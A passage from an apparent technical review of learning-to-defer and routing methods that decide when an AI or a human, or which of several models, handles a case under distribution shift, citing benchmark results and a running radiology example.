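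The synthetic test is the only one in the series that suggests a detector can usefully divide cases between the human and the AI under a large shift. At the larger shifts, the version with the detector had a higher average than the human, the AI and the plain joint system, but its gains were within the noise.

The results also depend on which human receives the case. Gao and colleagues normally give each deferred sentence to one of five annotators at random. One annotator was right only 64% of the time, and the others between 82% and 93%. In a test without a shift, a version that learned which annotator to ask raised the total from 237.5 to 257.3 and never used the weakest one. The human benchmark in the shifted tests is therefore lower than a team could achieve by choosing annotators well.

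### The cost of deferring every unfamiliar case

People with limited time cannot read every case. In the hospital with the new children's ward, children's films (D) make up 10% of new cases, and films with lung scars (C) make up 27%. Suppose the radiologist can read 20% of all films. Without a detector, the radiologist spends all of that time on C films, and has a 25-point advantage over the AI on each. A detector that flags every children's film takes up half of the radiologist's time.

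Each children's film then displaces a C film, so deferring the children's films improves the hospital's accuracy only if the radiologist's advantage on them exceeds 25 points. If that advantage is 10 points, the detector lowers overall accuracy by 1.5 points, even though every film it flags goes to the better reader. A false alarm does more harm, because an A film flagged by mistake goes to a reader who is 5 points worse on it and displaces a C film on which that reader is 25 points better, for a total loss of 30 points.

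If a large shift causes the detector to flag every new film, the hospital still has to decide which fifth of them the radiologist should read. The system could rank films by how unusual they are, but the radiologist wouldn't necessarily help most with the most unusual ones.

The fixed bonus for the human in Charusaie and Samadi's rule is less rigid because the router can still leave an unfamiliar film to the AI if the AI's estimated lead is large enough. But that estimate would rely on extrapolation, which the detector was meant to avoid.

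### Unfamiliar cases and wrong answers

A detector is meant to find cases that differ from the historical ones. For deferral, the hospital wants to find those on which the AI is likely to be wrong and the radiologist right. The two sets can be quite different. Suppose the AI is right on 70% of the children's films and as accurate as before on the other kinds:

| Kind | Share of films | AI errors, as a share of all films |
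|---|---|---|
| A | 36% | 1.8% |
| B | 27% | 5.4% |
| C | 27% | 10.8% |
| D (children) | 10% | 3.0% |

A perfect detector of unfamiliar films would flag only the D films. It would catch one in seven of the AI's errors, and the AI would have been right on seven in ten of the flagged films. Just over half of the errors are on C films, which are familiar but still difficult for the system.

Researchers have long studied the detection of wrong answers and of unfamiliar inputs together. *A Baseline for Detecting Misclassified and Out-of-Distribution Examples in Neural Networks* (2016) proposed one simple score for both, the highest softmax probability, which tends to be lower on wrong answers and on unfamiliar inputs than on correct answers. The paper also reported that this probability corresponds poorly to real confidence. Later work on out-of-distribution detection mostly tried to separate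 old data from new better than that score does.

Jaeger, Lüth and colleagues (2022), in *A Call to Reflect on Evaluation Practices for Failure Detection*, argue that research on detecting unfamiliar images measures the wrong thing. The stated purpose of most of these papers is to prevent silent errors, but they test whether a method can tell which dataset an image came from. For example, an ape of a breed missing from the training data may or may not count as an outlier, depending on the definition, but a classifier that distinguishes apes from bears may well label it correctly. The usual test also gives a method credit for keeping familiar images, including those that the classifier gets wrong.

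One study proposed scoring every method by the error rate among the cases the AI still answers, averaged over all possible cut-offs for deferral. It compared methods from four research fields on data that included tissue slides, wildlife photographs, images with 15 types of corruption at five strengths, and categories missing from the training data. Using the model's highest softmax probability as the confidence score worked best overall. More elaborate detectors had therefore not shown an overall advantage at the task that matters for deferral, though the softmax score may still be a poor guide to errors in absolute terms.

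Similarly, the benchmark *Failure Detection in Medical Image Classification* (2022) found that none of the advanced scores it tested consistently beat the softmax baseline across datasets. Methods previously shown to improve out-of-distribution detection or calibration were not necessarily better at finding errors on familiar images.

Improving a detector can even make errors harder to find. *Augmenting Softmax Information for Selective Classification with Out-of-Distribution Data* (2022) examined the energy score, which is computed from the network's raw outputs before the softmax step. The energy score separates familiar from unfamiliar inputs better than the highest softmax probability does. The paper found that this gain came from the familiar inputs the model got wrong, whose scores moved closer to those of the inputs it got right. The scores of unfamiliar inputs did not move further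 away. In a hospital, such a detector would be better at telling unfamiliar films from familiar ones, but it would leave more wrong diagnoses on C films with the AI.

### Predicting errors under a shift

An alternative is to predict errors directly. *Selective Question Answering under Domain Shift* (Kamath, Jia and Liang, 2020) tested this on question answering. The researchers trained a model on SQuAD, the source of the historical cases in Liu and colleagues' test, and tried it on an equal mixture of SQuAD questions and questions from one of five other datasets. The system could decline any question, and they measured how many it could answer while keeping 80% or 90% of its answers correct.

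The calibrator was a second model trained to predict whether the first model's answer would be right. It was a random forest, which combines the predictions of many decision trees. Its seven inputs were the length of the passage, the length of the answer and the first model's five highest softmax probabilities. It was trained on 1,600 SQuAD questions and 1,600 questions from another dataset, which was never the one used in the test. The results are averages over all 20 pairs of datasets.

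| Method | Questions answered at 80% accuracy | Questions answered at 90% accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Highest softmax probability | 48.2% | 21.1% |
| Same, with the extra data used to train the answering model | 51.8% | 22.8% |
| Calibrator trained on SQuAD only | 53.7% | 26.7% |
| Calibrator trained on SQuAD and the extra data | 56.1% | 29.4% |
| Perfect knowledge of which answers are right | 74.9% | 66.6% |

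The softmax probability did badly because the model was overconfident on unfamiliar questions, so the system answered too many of them. Unfamiliar questions from one source helped the calibrator recognise errors on questions from another, and were more useful for training the calibrator than for training the answering model.

Kamath and colleagues consider declining every unfamiliar question too conservative. Half of the test questions came from outside SQuAD, so even with a perfect detector of unfamiliar questions, the model could answer at most 50% of the questions. The last row of the table implies that the model had the right answer to about 60% of all questions. If it got 80% of the SQuAD questions right, it also got about 40% of the unfamiliar ones right, and declining them would have discarded those correct answers.

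Another approach was to run the model 30 times with parts of the network switched off at random. Averaging the probabilities from these runs allowed the system to answer 57.5% of questions at 80% accuracy, slightly more than with the best calibrator in the table, but required 30 times as much computation. Using only the amount of disagreement between runs, the system could answer just 24.5% at the same accuracy. Disagreement is a common measure of a model's uncertainty, so this result suggests checking any uncertainty score against actual errors before using it to decide which cases to defer.

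Later researchers improved the calibrators by giving them more information. According to the review in *Getting MoRE out of Mixture of Language Model Reasoning Experts* (2023), Ye and Durrett added features from explanations of the model's predictions, Zhang and colleagues added a numerical representation of the question, and Xie and colleagues split multi-step reasoning questions into parts. The same paper found that agreement among several specialised models helps predict whether an answer is right.

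All these methods predict only the AI's errors. A hospital could train a calibrator on films from several other hospitals to estimate the AI's accuracy on unfamiliar films, but it would need a second calibrator, trained on radiologists' readings of such films, to estimate the radiologist's accuracy.

Better confidence scores can't remove that need. *A No Free Lunch Theorem for Human-AI Collaboration* (2024) proves that the predictions of a human and an AI do not in general show on which cases each is better, even if both give calibrated probabilities. An exception is a case where one of them is completely certain, because a calibrated predictor is right whenever it is certain. Otherwise, the developer needs data that include both predictions and the true outcome.

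### Deferring during a course of treatment

During a course of treatment, when the AI hands over to a clinician also matters, because each decision affects the patient's later condition. *Learning-to-defer for sequential medical decision-making under uncertainty* (Joshi, Parbhoo and Doshi-Velez, 2022) gives the example of an AI that recommends staying on pills when a clinician would switch to an injection. A router that accounts only for the immediate result may leave the patient with the AI until the harm is irreversible.

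Their method compares deferring now with deferring one step later. Let V_AI be the patient's expected long-term outcome if the AI acts now, and V_human the same if the clinician acts now, with the deferral policy deciding who acts at every later step. The system defers when

P(V_AI < V_human − c) > τ

where c is the cost of the clinician's time and τ a threshold that the developer sets. The probability reflects uncertainty about how patients' conditions change. The system draws many plausible models of these changes from the clinicians' records, works backwards from the last step of the treatment in each one, and counts how often deferring now comes out ahead. If it does so in 70 of 100 models and τ is 0.5, the clinician takes over.

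Joshi and colleagues designed the method for an AI policy that moves to a new hospital with different or changing patients, where regulators may not allow retraining. They let the relation between a patient's state, the treatment and the next state vary over time, which goes beyond covariate shift. In tests on synthetic, partly synthetic and real data, accounting for these changes gave a better trade-off between patients' outcomes and the number of deferrals.

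The method needs records of clinicians' decisions from the new hospital, so it can't help with the first patients there. Where there are few such records, the sampled models' predictions differ, and the probability tends towards the middle of its range. Setting τ at 0.3 will then send many unfamiliar patients to the clinician, while setting it at 0.7 will leave many of them with the AI.

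## Benchmark tests of routers between AI models

Tests of deferral to real people tend to be small because every human answer costs money. Routing queries between language models poses the same decision problem, and researchers can test routers on tens of thousands of queries. Developers use these routers because models differ in price and strengths, so a cheap model can answer many of the queries.

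### How the tests work

A routing benchmark is a large table. Researchers put every question to every candidate model and record whether each answer was right and what it cost. They can then score any router by looking up the results of the models it picks, without running a model again. Torti, Rimoldi and colleagues (2026), in *Embedding Geometry Shapes LLM Routing*, used two such tables: RouterBench, with 34,771 questions and 11 models, and SPROUT, with 43,887 questions and 13 models. They scored each choice by its utility,

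u = r − λ · c

where r is the quality of the answer (usually 1 if right and 0 if wrong), c its cost in dollars, and λ the weight given to cost.

Researchers imitate a shift by leaving a whole subject or dataset out of the training data and testing the router on it. The recorded answers stay the same, so the best model for each question doesn't change. This is covariate shift without overlap, and any loss it causes comes from the router failing to choose the best model.

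The natural baseline is to send every question to the single best model. In the hospital example with unlimited human time, the radiologist reads every film, which gives 89.5% accuracy before the mining town's patients arrive and 88.5% afterwards. The best rule gives 93% and 90.5%. Routing can therefore add at most 3.5 points before the change and 2 points after it, and a router whose mistakes lose more than that is less accurate than the baseline.

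### From science questions to the humanities

In *LLM Router*, Varshney, Surla and colleagues (2026) tested six routers that choose among nine models, including Claude Opus 4.6, GPT-5.4 and several cheaper ones. They trained the routers on 4,722 science and mathematics questions from MMLU-Pro, a multiple-choice exam, and tested them on 3,503 questions from the humanities and social sciences. For comparison, they trained the same routers on questions of every kind. In a harder test, they excluded Humanity's Last Exam, a set of research-level problems, from the training data and tested the routers on 1,225 of its questions.

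Five of the routers use text embeddings, which are lists of numbers that place questions with similar meanings close together. The sixth, SharedTrunkNet, passes the question through an openly available language model and uses that model's internal activations, read before the model writes an answer, to predict whether each candidate model would be right.

| Router | Humanities: trained on everything / science only | Loss (points) | Last Exam: trained with / without it | Loss (points) |
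|---|---|---|---|---|
| SharedTrunkNet | 88.9% / 88.2% | 0.7 | 44.3% / 32.9% | 11.4 |
| Separate network for each model | 86.9% / 86.5% | 0.4 | 39.0% / 12.8% | 26.2 |
| One network for all models | 88.5% / 87.2% | 1.3 | 42.9% / 30.9% | 12.1 |
| Matrix factorization | 86.0% / 81.9% | 4.1 | 41.6% / 19.0% | 22.6 |
| Nearest neighbours | 85.8% / 85.4% | 0.4 | 29.8% / 23.4% | 6.4 |
| GraphRouter | 91.3% / 85.6% | 5.7 | 50.0% / 32.9% | 17.1 |

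GraphRouter was the best router without a shift, but it lost the most in the humanities test and dropped to fourth place.

The table probably overstates these losses, however. The nine models had answered 14,469 questions, and the researchers normally set aside 15% of them for testing. That is about 2,170, fewer than the 3,503 humanities questions in this comparison. Unless the researchers made a separate split for it, at least 1,300 of the humanities questions were also in the training data of the routers trained on everything. GraphRouter's lead may well come from this overlap. On the ordinary test set, it was 2.9 points less accurate than the best single model, while SharedTrunkNet was 1.2 points more accurate.

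All nine models were right on 52.5% of the questions and all nine were wrong on 12.8%, so a router could affect the result on only about a third. Varshney and colleagues give no figure for the best single model in either shift test, so it is unclear whether any of the routers was still worth using.

On the Last Exam questions, the five embedding routers were poor at predicting which answers would be right. Their ranking scores were between 54% and 55%, where 50% is chance, compared with 64% for SharedTrunkNet. GraphRouter still tied with SharedTrunkNet on accuracy, perhaps because both sent most questions to the same strong model.

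*VL-RouterBench* (2025), which covers questions about images, found a milder effect. One router's combined score for accuracy and cost fell from 73.3 to 68.9 on three unseen datasets. But each unseen dataset belonged to a broad task group, such as reading charts, that the training data also covered.

### Why similar questions can mislead

Torti and colleagues traced the failure on unfamiliar questions to the embeddings. They studied a simple router that finds the 100 training questions closest in meaning to a new question and picks the model with the highest average utility on them. When the training data include the new question's dataset, at least 95% of those 100 questions come from it.

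When the researchers removed that dataset, one other dataset supplied, on average, 78% of the neighbours on RouterBench and 84% on SPROUT. This dataset was often close in topic or wording, but its results were rarely the best predictor of which model to choose. As a result, the router did no better than always using the best single model.

| Method on unseen datasets | Average utility, RouterBench | Average utility, SPROUT |
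|---|---|---|
| Best single model | 0.662 | 0.758 |
| Neighbours by meaning | 0.662 | 0.753 |
| Neighbours by meaning, same answer format only | 0.697 | 0.758 |
| Neighbours by a language model's internal state | 0.701 | 0.773 |

Replacing the embedding with a language model's internal state gave better neighbours, which nearly always had the same answer format (multiple choice or free text) as the new question. Restricting the embedding's neighbours to questions with the same format recovered about 90% of the improvement on RouterBench but only about a quarter on SPROUT, so format doesn't fully explain it.

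These utilities are averages over 13 values of λ, and much of the gain came from saving money. On RouterBench, using the internal state only to predict costs was enough to reach 0.697. When cost didn't count (λ = 0), no router beat the best single model on unfamiliar questions.

To beat the best model on accuracy, a router must find questions that this model gets wrong and a weaker one gets right. Torti and colleagues point out that some of these cases may be luck, because language models' answers are partly random and the tables record only one answer per model for each question. Suppose one model has an 80% chance of being right on every question and another has a 70% chance, independently. Only the weaker model will be right on about 14% of the questions, and choosing with hindsight would score about 94%. But no router's expected accuracy can exceed 80%, because the stronger model is the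 better choice for every question.

### Unseen datasets and unseen domains

A router might generalise better if it described what a query requires instead of the query's topic. In *SeLMRoute*, Perifanis, Pavlidis and Symeonidis (2026) tested this idea on 11,481 queries from 15 datasets, with 20 small candidate models. An AI model first answers 16 fixed questions about each query, such as whether it needs mathematics and how many constraints the answer must satisfy. A second model uses the resulting probabilities to predict how well each candidate will do.

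On familiar datasets, SeLMRoute reached 72.6% accuracy, 3.4 points above the best single model's 69.2%. When the researchers held out one dataset at a time, two versions of the router scored 67.0% and 67.3%. When they held out a whole domain, such as mathematics or code, the same two versions scored 65.7% and 65.4%. These held-out scores were about 2 to 4 points below the single model's. A router based on ordinary text embeddings did better on unseen domains, at 67.3%, but still scored below the single model.

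When the training data contain no mathematics, the 16 questions still make sense for a mathematics problem, but the router lacks evidence about which candidates do well on such problems. Much of its success on familiar data came from this kind of evidence. In a related test on familiar datasets, a router that knew only a test question's broad domain scored 71.1%, compared with 68.8% for the best single model and 72.1% for SeLMRoute.

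Perifanis and colleagues also let the router reject queries whose descriptions were uncertain, using a threshold set on familiar data. On unseen domains, it rejected about 3% of queries, and accuracy rose only from 65.3% to 65.4%. A description can have low uncertainty even if the router has no data on how the candidate models perform on similar questions.

SeLMRoute's baseline had an unfair advantage because it was the single model that scored best on the test questions themselves. In *False Floors*, Bhatti and Vaddina (2026) checked how much this advantage matters in the benchmark that supplied SeLMRoute's data. With all 20 models available, it made no difference, even when whole datasets were held out. The choice of baseline therefore doesn't explain SeLMRoute's poor result on unseen datasets.

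### Random splits and hindsight in safety tests

A safety router sends each request to the model it predicts is least likely to respond harmfully. Bhatti and Vaddina studied 44 models' responses to 393 requests in seven categories, such as copyright violations. When they split the requests randomly into training and test sets, the router's harm predictions had a ranking score of 85.6%. When they held out whole categories from training, the score fell to 65.1%.

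With a random split, the router can learn how each model behaves in every category that appears in the test. This is a fair test if the mix of requests will stay the same, and the router beat the best single model on average under random splits. But safety routers are partly meant for requests unlike those seen before, and a random split is too easy a test of how they handle such requests.

The next table shows the share of harmful responses for model pools of different sizes, with categories held out of training. One baseline is the model that was safest on the training requests. The other is the model that was safest on the test requests, which nobody could have known in advance.

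| Models in the pool | Safest model in training | Safest model with hindsight | Router |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 23.0% | 18.7% | 22.3% |
| 3 | 19.5% | 12.8% | 18.1% |
| 5 | 16.2% | 6.5% | 13.9% |
| 44 | 11.3% | 0.0% | 8.2% |

The router performs poorly compared with the hindsight baseline but slightly better than the training baseline, which is the one a developer could use in practice. Little of this advantage comes from judging individual requests. In most of the pools, the tuned router sent every test request to the same model as the training baseline, so its median advantage was zero.

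The size of the hindsight effect varies with the dataset and with how harm is judged. Using a test they had fixed beforehand, Bhatti and Vaddina found a clear increase under held-out categories in three of seven safety datasets. With all 44 models, the gap between the two baselines was 11.3 points when either of two automated judges could label a response harmful, but 1.2 points when only one of those judges was used.

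### When low confidence is enough

The routers above learn from the results of all the candidate models. A confidence-based cascade uses only the first model's confidence, and Jitkrittum and colleagues worked out in 2023 when that gives the best trade-off between accuracy and the number of deferrals. Write p₁(x) and p₂(x) for the two models' chances of being right. For every pair of cases x and x′, the condition is

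p₁(x) ≤ p₁(x′) exactly when p₁(x) − p₂(x) ≤ p₁(x′) − p₂(x′)

In other words, ranking cases by the first model's accuracy must give the same order as ranking them by its accuracy minus the second model's. The second model's accuracy can still vary from case to case.

The hospital's original films meet this condition, because the AI's accuracy falls from A to B to C while the radiologist's advantage rises. A shift in the case mix doesn't change either order.

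A new kind of film can violate the condition. Suppose the AI is right on 70% of the children's films and the radiologist on 72%. A perfectly calibrated cascade would defer these films before the B films because the AI is less accurate on them, even though the radiologist's advantage is only 2 points on children's films, compared with 10 on B films.

Shift can also make a model's confidence wrong. Jitkrittum and colleagues trained two image classifiers on 100 classes, some with 500 training images each and others with 50, then tested them on equal numbers of images from every class. The larger model did better on the rare classes. A deferral rule trained on both models' results accounted for this and outperformed a confidence threshold. The test changed how common the classes were, so it involved label shift rather than covariate shift.

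Mitra, Kushwaha and Bießmann (2026), in *Accuracy and Robustness of Model Cascades Under Data Perturbations*, tested something closer to covariate shift by adding noise, blur and other damage to images without changing what they showed. They kept the confidence threshold at 0.7 throughout. On a ten-class task with mild noise, the large model was right on 84% of images and the small one on 67%. But the small model's confidence had become a poor guide to which images to defer, and the cascade was about 19 points less accurate than it could have been with better routing. On a 100-class task with severe noise, both models were right less than 10% of the time, so deferral could not help.

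When the images changed gradually over 30 frames, the cascade deferred less often. On the ten-class task, its deferral rate fell from 50.5% to between 34% and 39%, while its accuracy fell from 92% to between 80% and 85%. In a hospital, such a system would send the radiologist fewer cases just as the AI was getting worse. *Beyond Accuracy* (2026) reports a similar problem in models for satellite images. Under shift, these models often made errors with high confidence, and deferring uncertain cases could not catch those errors.

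For language models, confidence may be of little use even without a shift. Wu, Zhu and colleagues (2026), in *Towards Fair and Comprehensive Evaluation of Routers in Collaborative LLM Systems*, tested five measures of a small model's uncertainty. The measures' average ranking scores for predicting the model's correct answers were 49% to 57% on familiar kinds of question and 49% to 55% on unfamiliar ones. A router that read the model's internal states and was trained on several subjects at once scored 69% on familiar kinds and 65% on unfamiliar ones. These scores cover only the small model's accuracy, not the large model's.

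A threshold may also fail to transfer between tasks. *SHIFT-JEV* (2026) suggests that one reason is the number of possible answers, since a highest probability of 60% means something different with two options than with ten. *Conformal Cascade* (2026) replaces the confidence threshold with a set of plausible answers and defers according to its size. With K models and a chosen error level α, the set from the model that answers contains the right answer with probability at least 1 − Kα. For three models and α = 5%, that is 85%, but standard conformal guarantees of this kind don't cover a shift.

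### What carries over to human deferral

Cascades and human deferral share the same mathematics, so deferral to humans can fail in the same ways. A hospital's router could estimate a radiologist's accuracy on a new film from old films that look similar but are much easier to read. Developers can also use the same test designs, holding out a whole hospital, scanner type or age group instead of a random sample of films, and choosing the baseline using only the training data.

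The comparison with the best single decider applies to human deferral only if people have time to take every case. A language model can usually take every query, but the radiologist in the example can read only 20% of the films. The baseline is therefore the AI alone, which is right on 80% of the films after the mining town's patients arrive. Even the outdated deferral rule is right on 84% when the films beyond the radiologist's capacity are returned to the AI at random. So a router can be worth having in a hospital even if an equivalent router would lose to the best single model in a benchmark.

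Human answers are also much harder to collect. A radiologist who reads 200 films a day would need about 174 days to read as many films as RouterBench has questions, even reading each only once. Researchers can ask a language model the same question ten times to separate skill from luck, but a radiologist who rereads a film may remember it. Radiologists also vary in skill, so one radiologist's readings may not predict another's well.

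The benchmarks use fixed records of each model's answers. They can measure how well a router handles unfamiliar questions, but they can't test what happens if the second decider's accuracy changes after deployment.

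## Whether human accuracy stays the same

A person's accuracy can change from one test to the next, unlike a language model's recorded answers. The corrections for covariate shift assume that human accuracy stays the same, and a policy of sending unfamiliar cases to people assumes that they handle those cases better than the AI does.

### People and AI on unfamiliar cases

In *Understanding the Effect of Out-of-distribution Examples and Interactive Explanations*, Liu, Lai and Tan (2021) compared crowd workers with simple linear classifiers on three tasks. Two involved predictions from criminal defendants' records. One was whether a defendant would break the terms of pretrial release, and the other was whether a defendant would reoffend within two years. In the third task, people read an online biography and picked the person's profession from a list of five.

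To create unfamiliar cases, the researchers trained the classifiers only on defendants above an age limit of 25 or 26 and on biographies of at least 281 characters. They then tested the classifiers on younger defendants and shorter biographies as well. Each participant judged ten familiar and ten unfamiliar cases. The table gives the results for participants who worked without AI help.

| Task | People, familiar / unfamiliar | AI, familiar / unfamiliar | Human advantage in points, familiar / unfamiliar |
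|---|---|---|---|
| Pretrial release | 60.9% / 55.9% | 68.4% / 55.0% | −7.5 / +0.9 |
| Reoffending | 60.0% / 54.5% | 65.5% / 56.1% | −5.5 / −1.6 |
| Professions | 63.5% / 68.4% | 84.1% / 76.6% | −20.6 / −8.2 |

On unfamiliar cases, human accuracy improved relative to the AI's on every task, mainly because the AI got worse. But people were more accurate than the AI on only one task, by less than a point, and that lead was not statistically significant. Sending them every unfamiliar case would have lowered accuracy by 1.6 points on the reoffending task and 8.2 points on the professions task.

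People's accuracy also differed by about 5 points between familiar and unfamiliar cases, and not always in the same direction. Assuming equal accuracy, as Gao and colleagues did for digits, would have led to a poor deferral policy for reoffending. A developer who expected people to stay at 60.0% would have predicted a human advantage of 3.9 points on the unfamiliar cases and deferred them all.

The participants were crowd workers rather than judges, and the AI they were compared with was a linear classifier, which is a weak model. But the researchers chose the age and length limits that reduced the AI's accuracy the most, which favoured the crowd workers. With a milder shift, the crowd workers would probably have been further behind the AI.

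Stronger models make it harder to assume that people are more accurate on unusual cases. Geirhos, Narayanappa and colleagues (2021), in *Partial Success in Closing the Gap Between Human and Machine Vision*, collected 85,120 answers from 90 people on distorted and otherwise unusual images. The best image models were more accurate than the people on most of the image sets. Participants saw each image for only a fraction of a second, so the result is little evidence of how a radiologist would perform with minutes to study a film. People and models also made different mistakes, so a person who is less accurate overall can still be the better choice for some images.

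Those cases are hard to identify when the topic changes. *Robust Human-AI Complementarity under Uncertainty* (2026) combined human and AI predictions in a weighted sum, fitted the weights on some topics and tested them on a topic left out. On ForecastBench, a set of forecasting questions, the results varied widely. For questions about prices, weights fitted on other topics worked better than weights fitted on price questions, perhaps because the other topics provided more training data. On some other topics, the relation between human and AI predictions changed a lot. A router chooses between human and AI predictions instead of combining them, but it also has to learn how they relate, so it could fail on a new topic for the same reason.

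### When people see the AI's answer

Some systems show the person the AI's answer along with the deferred case. Liu, Lai and Tan tested several versions of this, some with explanations participants could explore by changing a defendant's details. In every version, people with the AI's help were less accurate than the AI alone on familiar cases and not significantly more accurate on unfamiliar ones.

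People did not reliably become more sceptical when the AI got worse. On unfamiliar cases, they mostly agreed with it less often in the two tasks about defendants but tended to agree with it more on biographies. Chiang and Yin (2021), in *You’d Better Stop!*, also found that people relied on a model more on unfamiliar cases, where it was less accurate, according to the summary in *Human-AI Collaboration via Conditional Delegation* (2022). A hospital therefore can't assume its radiologists will notice when a shift has made the AI's suggestions unreliable.

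Professionals with their own sources of information can do better. De-Arteaga, Fogliato and Chouldechova (2020), in *A Case for Humans-in-the-Loop*, studied a child-welfare hotline in Allegheny County, Pennsylvania, where staff decide which calls about possible abuse or neglect to investigate. From August 2016, a tool showed them a risk score from 1 to 20. If the predicted risk of a child being removed from home was high enough, the tool labelled the investigation mandatory, and staff needed a supervisor's approval to decline it.

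A technical fault made some of the tool's database queries wrongly return zero, so some scores were too high or too low. The researchers later worked out the correct scores and compared them with what the staff had done. Staff investigated 66% of the calls labelled mandatory, but only 57% of the calls given that label by mistake.

They were better at catching scores that were too low. Among calls with a displayed score between 11 and 15, they investigated almost 60% of those that should have had a higher score and about 30% of the rest. The findings of the investigations support these choices. Investigators accepted more than half of the underestimated cases for services, compared with 15% of the others in that range.

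The staff had heard the call, could open the original records, and had done the job before the tool existed. These conditions probably matter as much as having a human involved. De-Arteaga and colleagues also expect people to be better at spotting a dog labelled as a cat than at predicting which children are at risk. The crowd workers' poor results on defendants are consistent with this.

The Allegheny case differs from deferral under covariate shift because the families had not changed and a person decided every call. If a router had used the same faulty records to close low-risk calls automatically, it might have closed some calls whose risk was underestimated before anyone could notice the mistake.

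### Accuracy that changes during the day

Experts' accuracy can change a lot even within a morning. Mou and colleagues cite a study in which 197 radiologists reading mammograms correctly cleared 82.7% of cancer-free cases in the early morning and 71.7% in the late morning.

Suppose the radiologist in the running example loses 11 percentage points of accuracy on every kind of film by late morning. On B films (patients over 70 without lung scars), the radiologist is now right 79% of the time and the AI 80%, so these films should go to the AI. C films (patients with scars) should still go to the radiologist, who is right on 74% of them against the AI's 60%. With unlimited human time and the mining town's patients included, the pair's accuracy falls from 90.5% to 83.9% if the router keeps sending B films to the radiologist, and to 84.2% if it sends them to the AI. The switch recovers only 0.3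 of the 6.6 points lost because the radiologist is only one point less accurate than the AI on B films.

Mou and colleagues write the time-dependent version of the best rule for deferring as

P_t(m = y | x) ≥ max over k of P(y = k | x)

They built two routers on this rule. The simpler one learns a separate "defer" output for each position in a working session, such as the tenth image. The other uses a recurrent network, which carries a memory from one case to the next. After each deferred case, this network takes as input whether the human was right. If the AI decided the case, the network keeps the last known result.

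They compared both with an ordinary router that ignores time. In the first test, the routers classified the small photographs of CIFAR-10, and the simulated humans' accuracy followed that of three crowd workers (annotators) who had each labelled 200 such images in order. The researchers then replayed the annotators' real answers. In the second test, on chest X-rays, the simulated radiologist's accuracy rose and fell over a working week. The results below are for the router with a memory, but the simpler one did about as well.

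| Test | Ordinary router | Router with a memory |
|---|---|---|
| Annotator 454, simulated | 90.4% | 93.7% |
| Annotator 1004, simulated | 91.5% | 93.7% |
| Annotator 54, simulated | 93.9% | 94.8% |
| Annotator 454, real answers | 87.7% | 91.5% |
| Annotator 1004, real answers | 89.0% | 90.8% |
| Annotator 54, real answers | 95.3% | 96.1% |
| Chest X-rays, general group (ranking score) | 79.2% | 83.6% |
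| Chest X-rays, emergency department (ranking score) | 77.4% | 80.6% |

In a third test, on hate speech with invented patterns of drift, the gains were between 0.9 and 1.4 points.

The real answers are the best evidence, because they also reflect which images each annotator found hard. The gain of 3.8 points for annotator 454 has a 95% interval from 1.7 to 6.0, but the gain for annotator 54 could be chance. The three annotators were also unusual, because the researchers picked them from the only 18 of 2,571 whose accuracy fell by more than 10 points between the first and second half of their session. Annotator 454 failed the dataset's attention checks, so accuracy may have dropped sharply late in that session because the annotator stopped trying.

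The chest X-ray result shows that the method can follow a strong drift in a simulated radiologist's accuracy, but not that a hospital would gain 4.4 points. The researchers took the pattern of drift from a study of how closely residents' draft reports matched the final ones. When they scaled it to the accuracy of real radiologists, between 69.5% and 88.5%, the drift was too small to change the decision to defer. So they amplified it until the simulated radiologist's accuracy ranged from 50% to 100%, and they call the test a stress test.

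### Learning a timetable or watching the person

Most of the gain came from learning when the person usually gets worse. When Mou and colleagues withheld all information about the human's recent answers, accuracy on the photographs fell by at most 0.36 points. This is convenient for a hospital, which may wait weeks to learn whether a radiologist was right, although the longest delay in the tests was ten images.

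A router that has learned how a person's accuracy usually changes during a session is less useful when that accuracy changes differently. The researchers lowered the simulated human's accuracy by 15 points for five images at a time, without retraining the router with a memory. Its lead over the ordinary router shrank from 3.3 to 2.4 points for annotator 454 and from 0.9 to 0.15 for annotator 54. Recent results helped more than before, but added only 0.58 points for annotator 454 and 0.20 for annotator 54. In another test, the session ran ten images longer than in training. When annotator 54 was also 10 points less accurate than at the end of the normal session, the router with a memory did 1.6 points worse than the ordinary one.

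A new case mix could make the radiologist tire earlier in the day. The mining town's patients raise the share of films worth deferring from 30% to 60%, so the radiologist may be as tired at 11 a.m. as they used to be at 3 p.m.

If the router stops deferring because the radiologist appears tired, it receives no more results from which to detect a recovery. Mou and colleagues suggest deferring a case occasionally to check. The random extra deferrals described earlier would do this, but slowly. If 1,000 films arrive over ten hours and the router has stopped deferring, a 2% rate gives two readings an hour, far too few to distinguish a radiologist who is right 90% of the time from one who is right 79% before the day ends. A scheduled return to normal deferral after lunch may work better, because it doesn't depend on detecting the recovery.

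### Readers the router has never met

Human accuracy may change when a different radiologist is on duty. *Learning to Defer to a Population* (Tailor, Patra et al., 2024) presents a router that can work with people whose answers were not in its training data. It compares the AI's chance of being right with P(m = y | x, e), the chance that the person on duty, e, is right about case x. The router estimates this second chance using a small set of the person's past answers, paired with the correct ones. An attention mechanism gives more weight to past cases that resemble the new one, so a radiologist who is weak overall can still receive the kinds of films they read well.

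They show why this is needed with three simulated experts who are right 1%, 80% and 95% of the time. A router trained on the average expert treated all three alike. It sent cases to the expert who was almost always wrong, and it didn't send the best expert some of the cases on which the AI could only guess. The new router never deferred to the worst expert and sent the best one all the cases on which the AI was guessing.

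The new router also did better than the average-expert router on photographs, traffic signs and images of skin lesions when the experts had different specialities. Its advantage shrank as the experts became more alike. The experts were all synthetic, with perfect accuracy on a few classes and a fixed chance of being right on the rest, which is a much simpler pattern than a real doctor's strengths.

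Tailor and colleagues suggest that a doctor could read some old cases as a warm-up before a work shift, and their tests used sets of 50 to 140 cases. Fifty films drawn from the hospital's old mix would include about five C films and no children's films. A radiologist who is right on 85% of C films would get all five right 44% of the time. The method can adapt to a new person, but under covariate shift the hospital also needs to know how accurate that person is on new kinds of film.

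When the router had none of a person's past answers, it left nearly 99% of cases to the AI. The researchers consider this safe, which it is if the AI is reliable. But an out-of-distribution detector would do the opposite with unfamiliar cases, sending them to a person. The researchers also mention using the average-expert router as a fallback until some answers are available.

### Teams that change while the router learns

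In *Online Learning-to-Defer with Varying Experts* (Dang, Montreuil and colleagues, 2026), the router keeps learning while in use. For each case, it receives the features and a list of available experts, chooses a diagnosis or an expert, and gets feedback only on whether that choice was right and what it cost. The theory covers covariate shift directly because it allows the mix of cases to change in any way, provided the relation between the recorded features and the outcome stays the same. The available experts and their accuracy may also change over time.

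The router sometimes picks an option at random, with a probability that falls over time, to learn about options it would not otherwise choose. Under the theory's assumptions, the total expected shortfall after T cases, compared with the best fixed rule, grows no faster than T^(2/3). The average expected shortfall per case therefore shrinks at least as fast as 1/T^(1/3). This limit falls slowly, since it takes a thousand times as many cases to make it ten times smaller.

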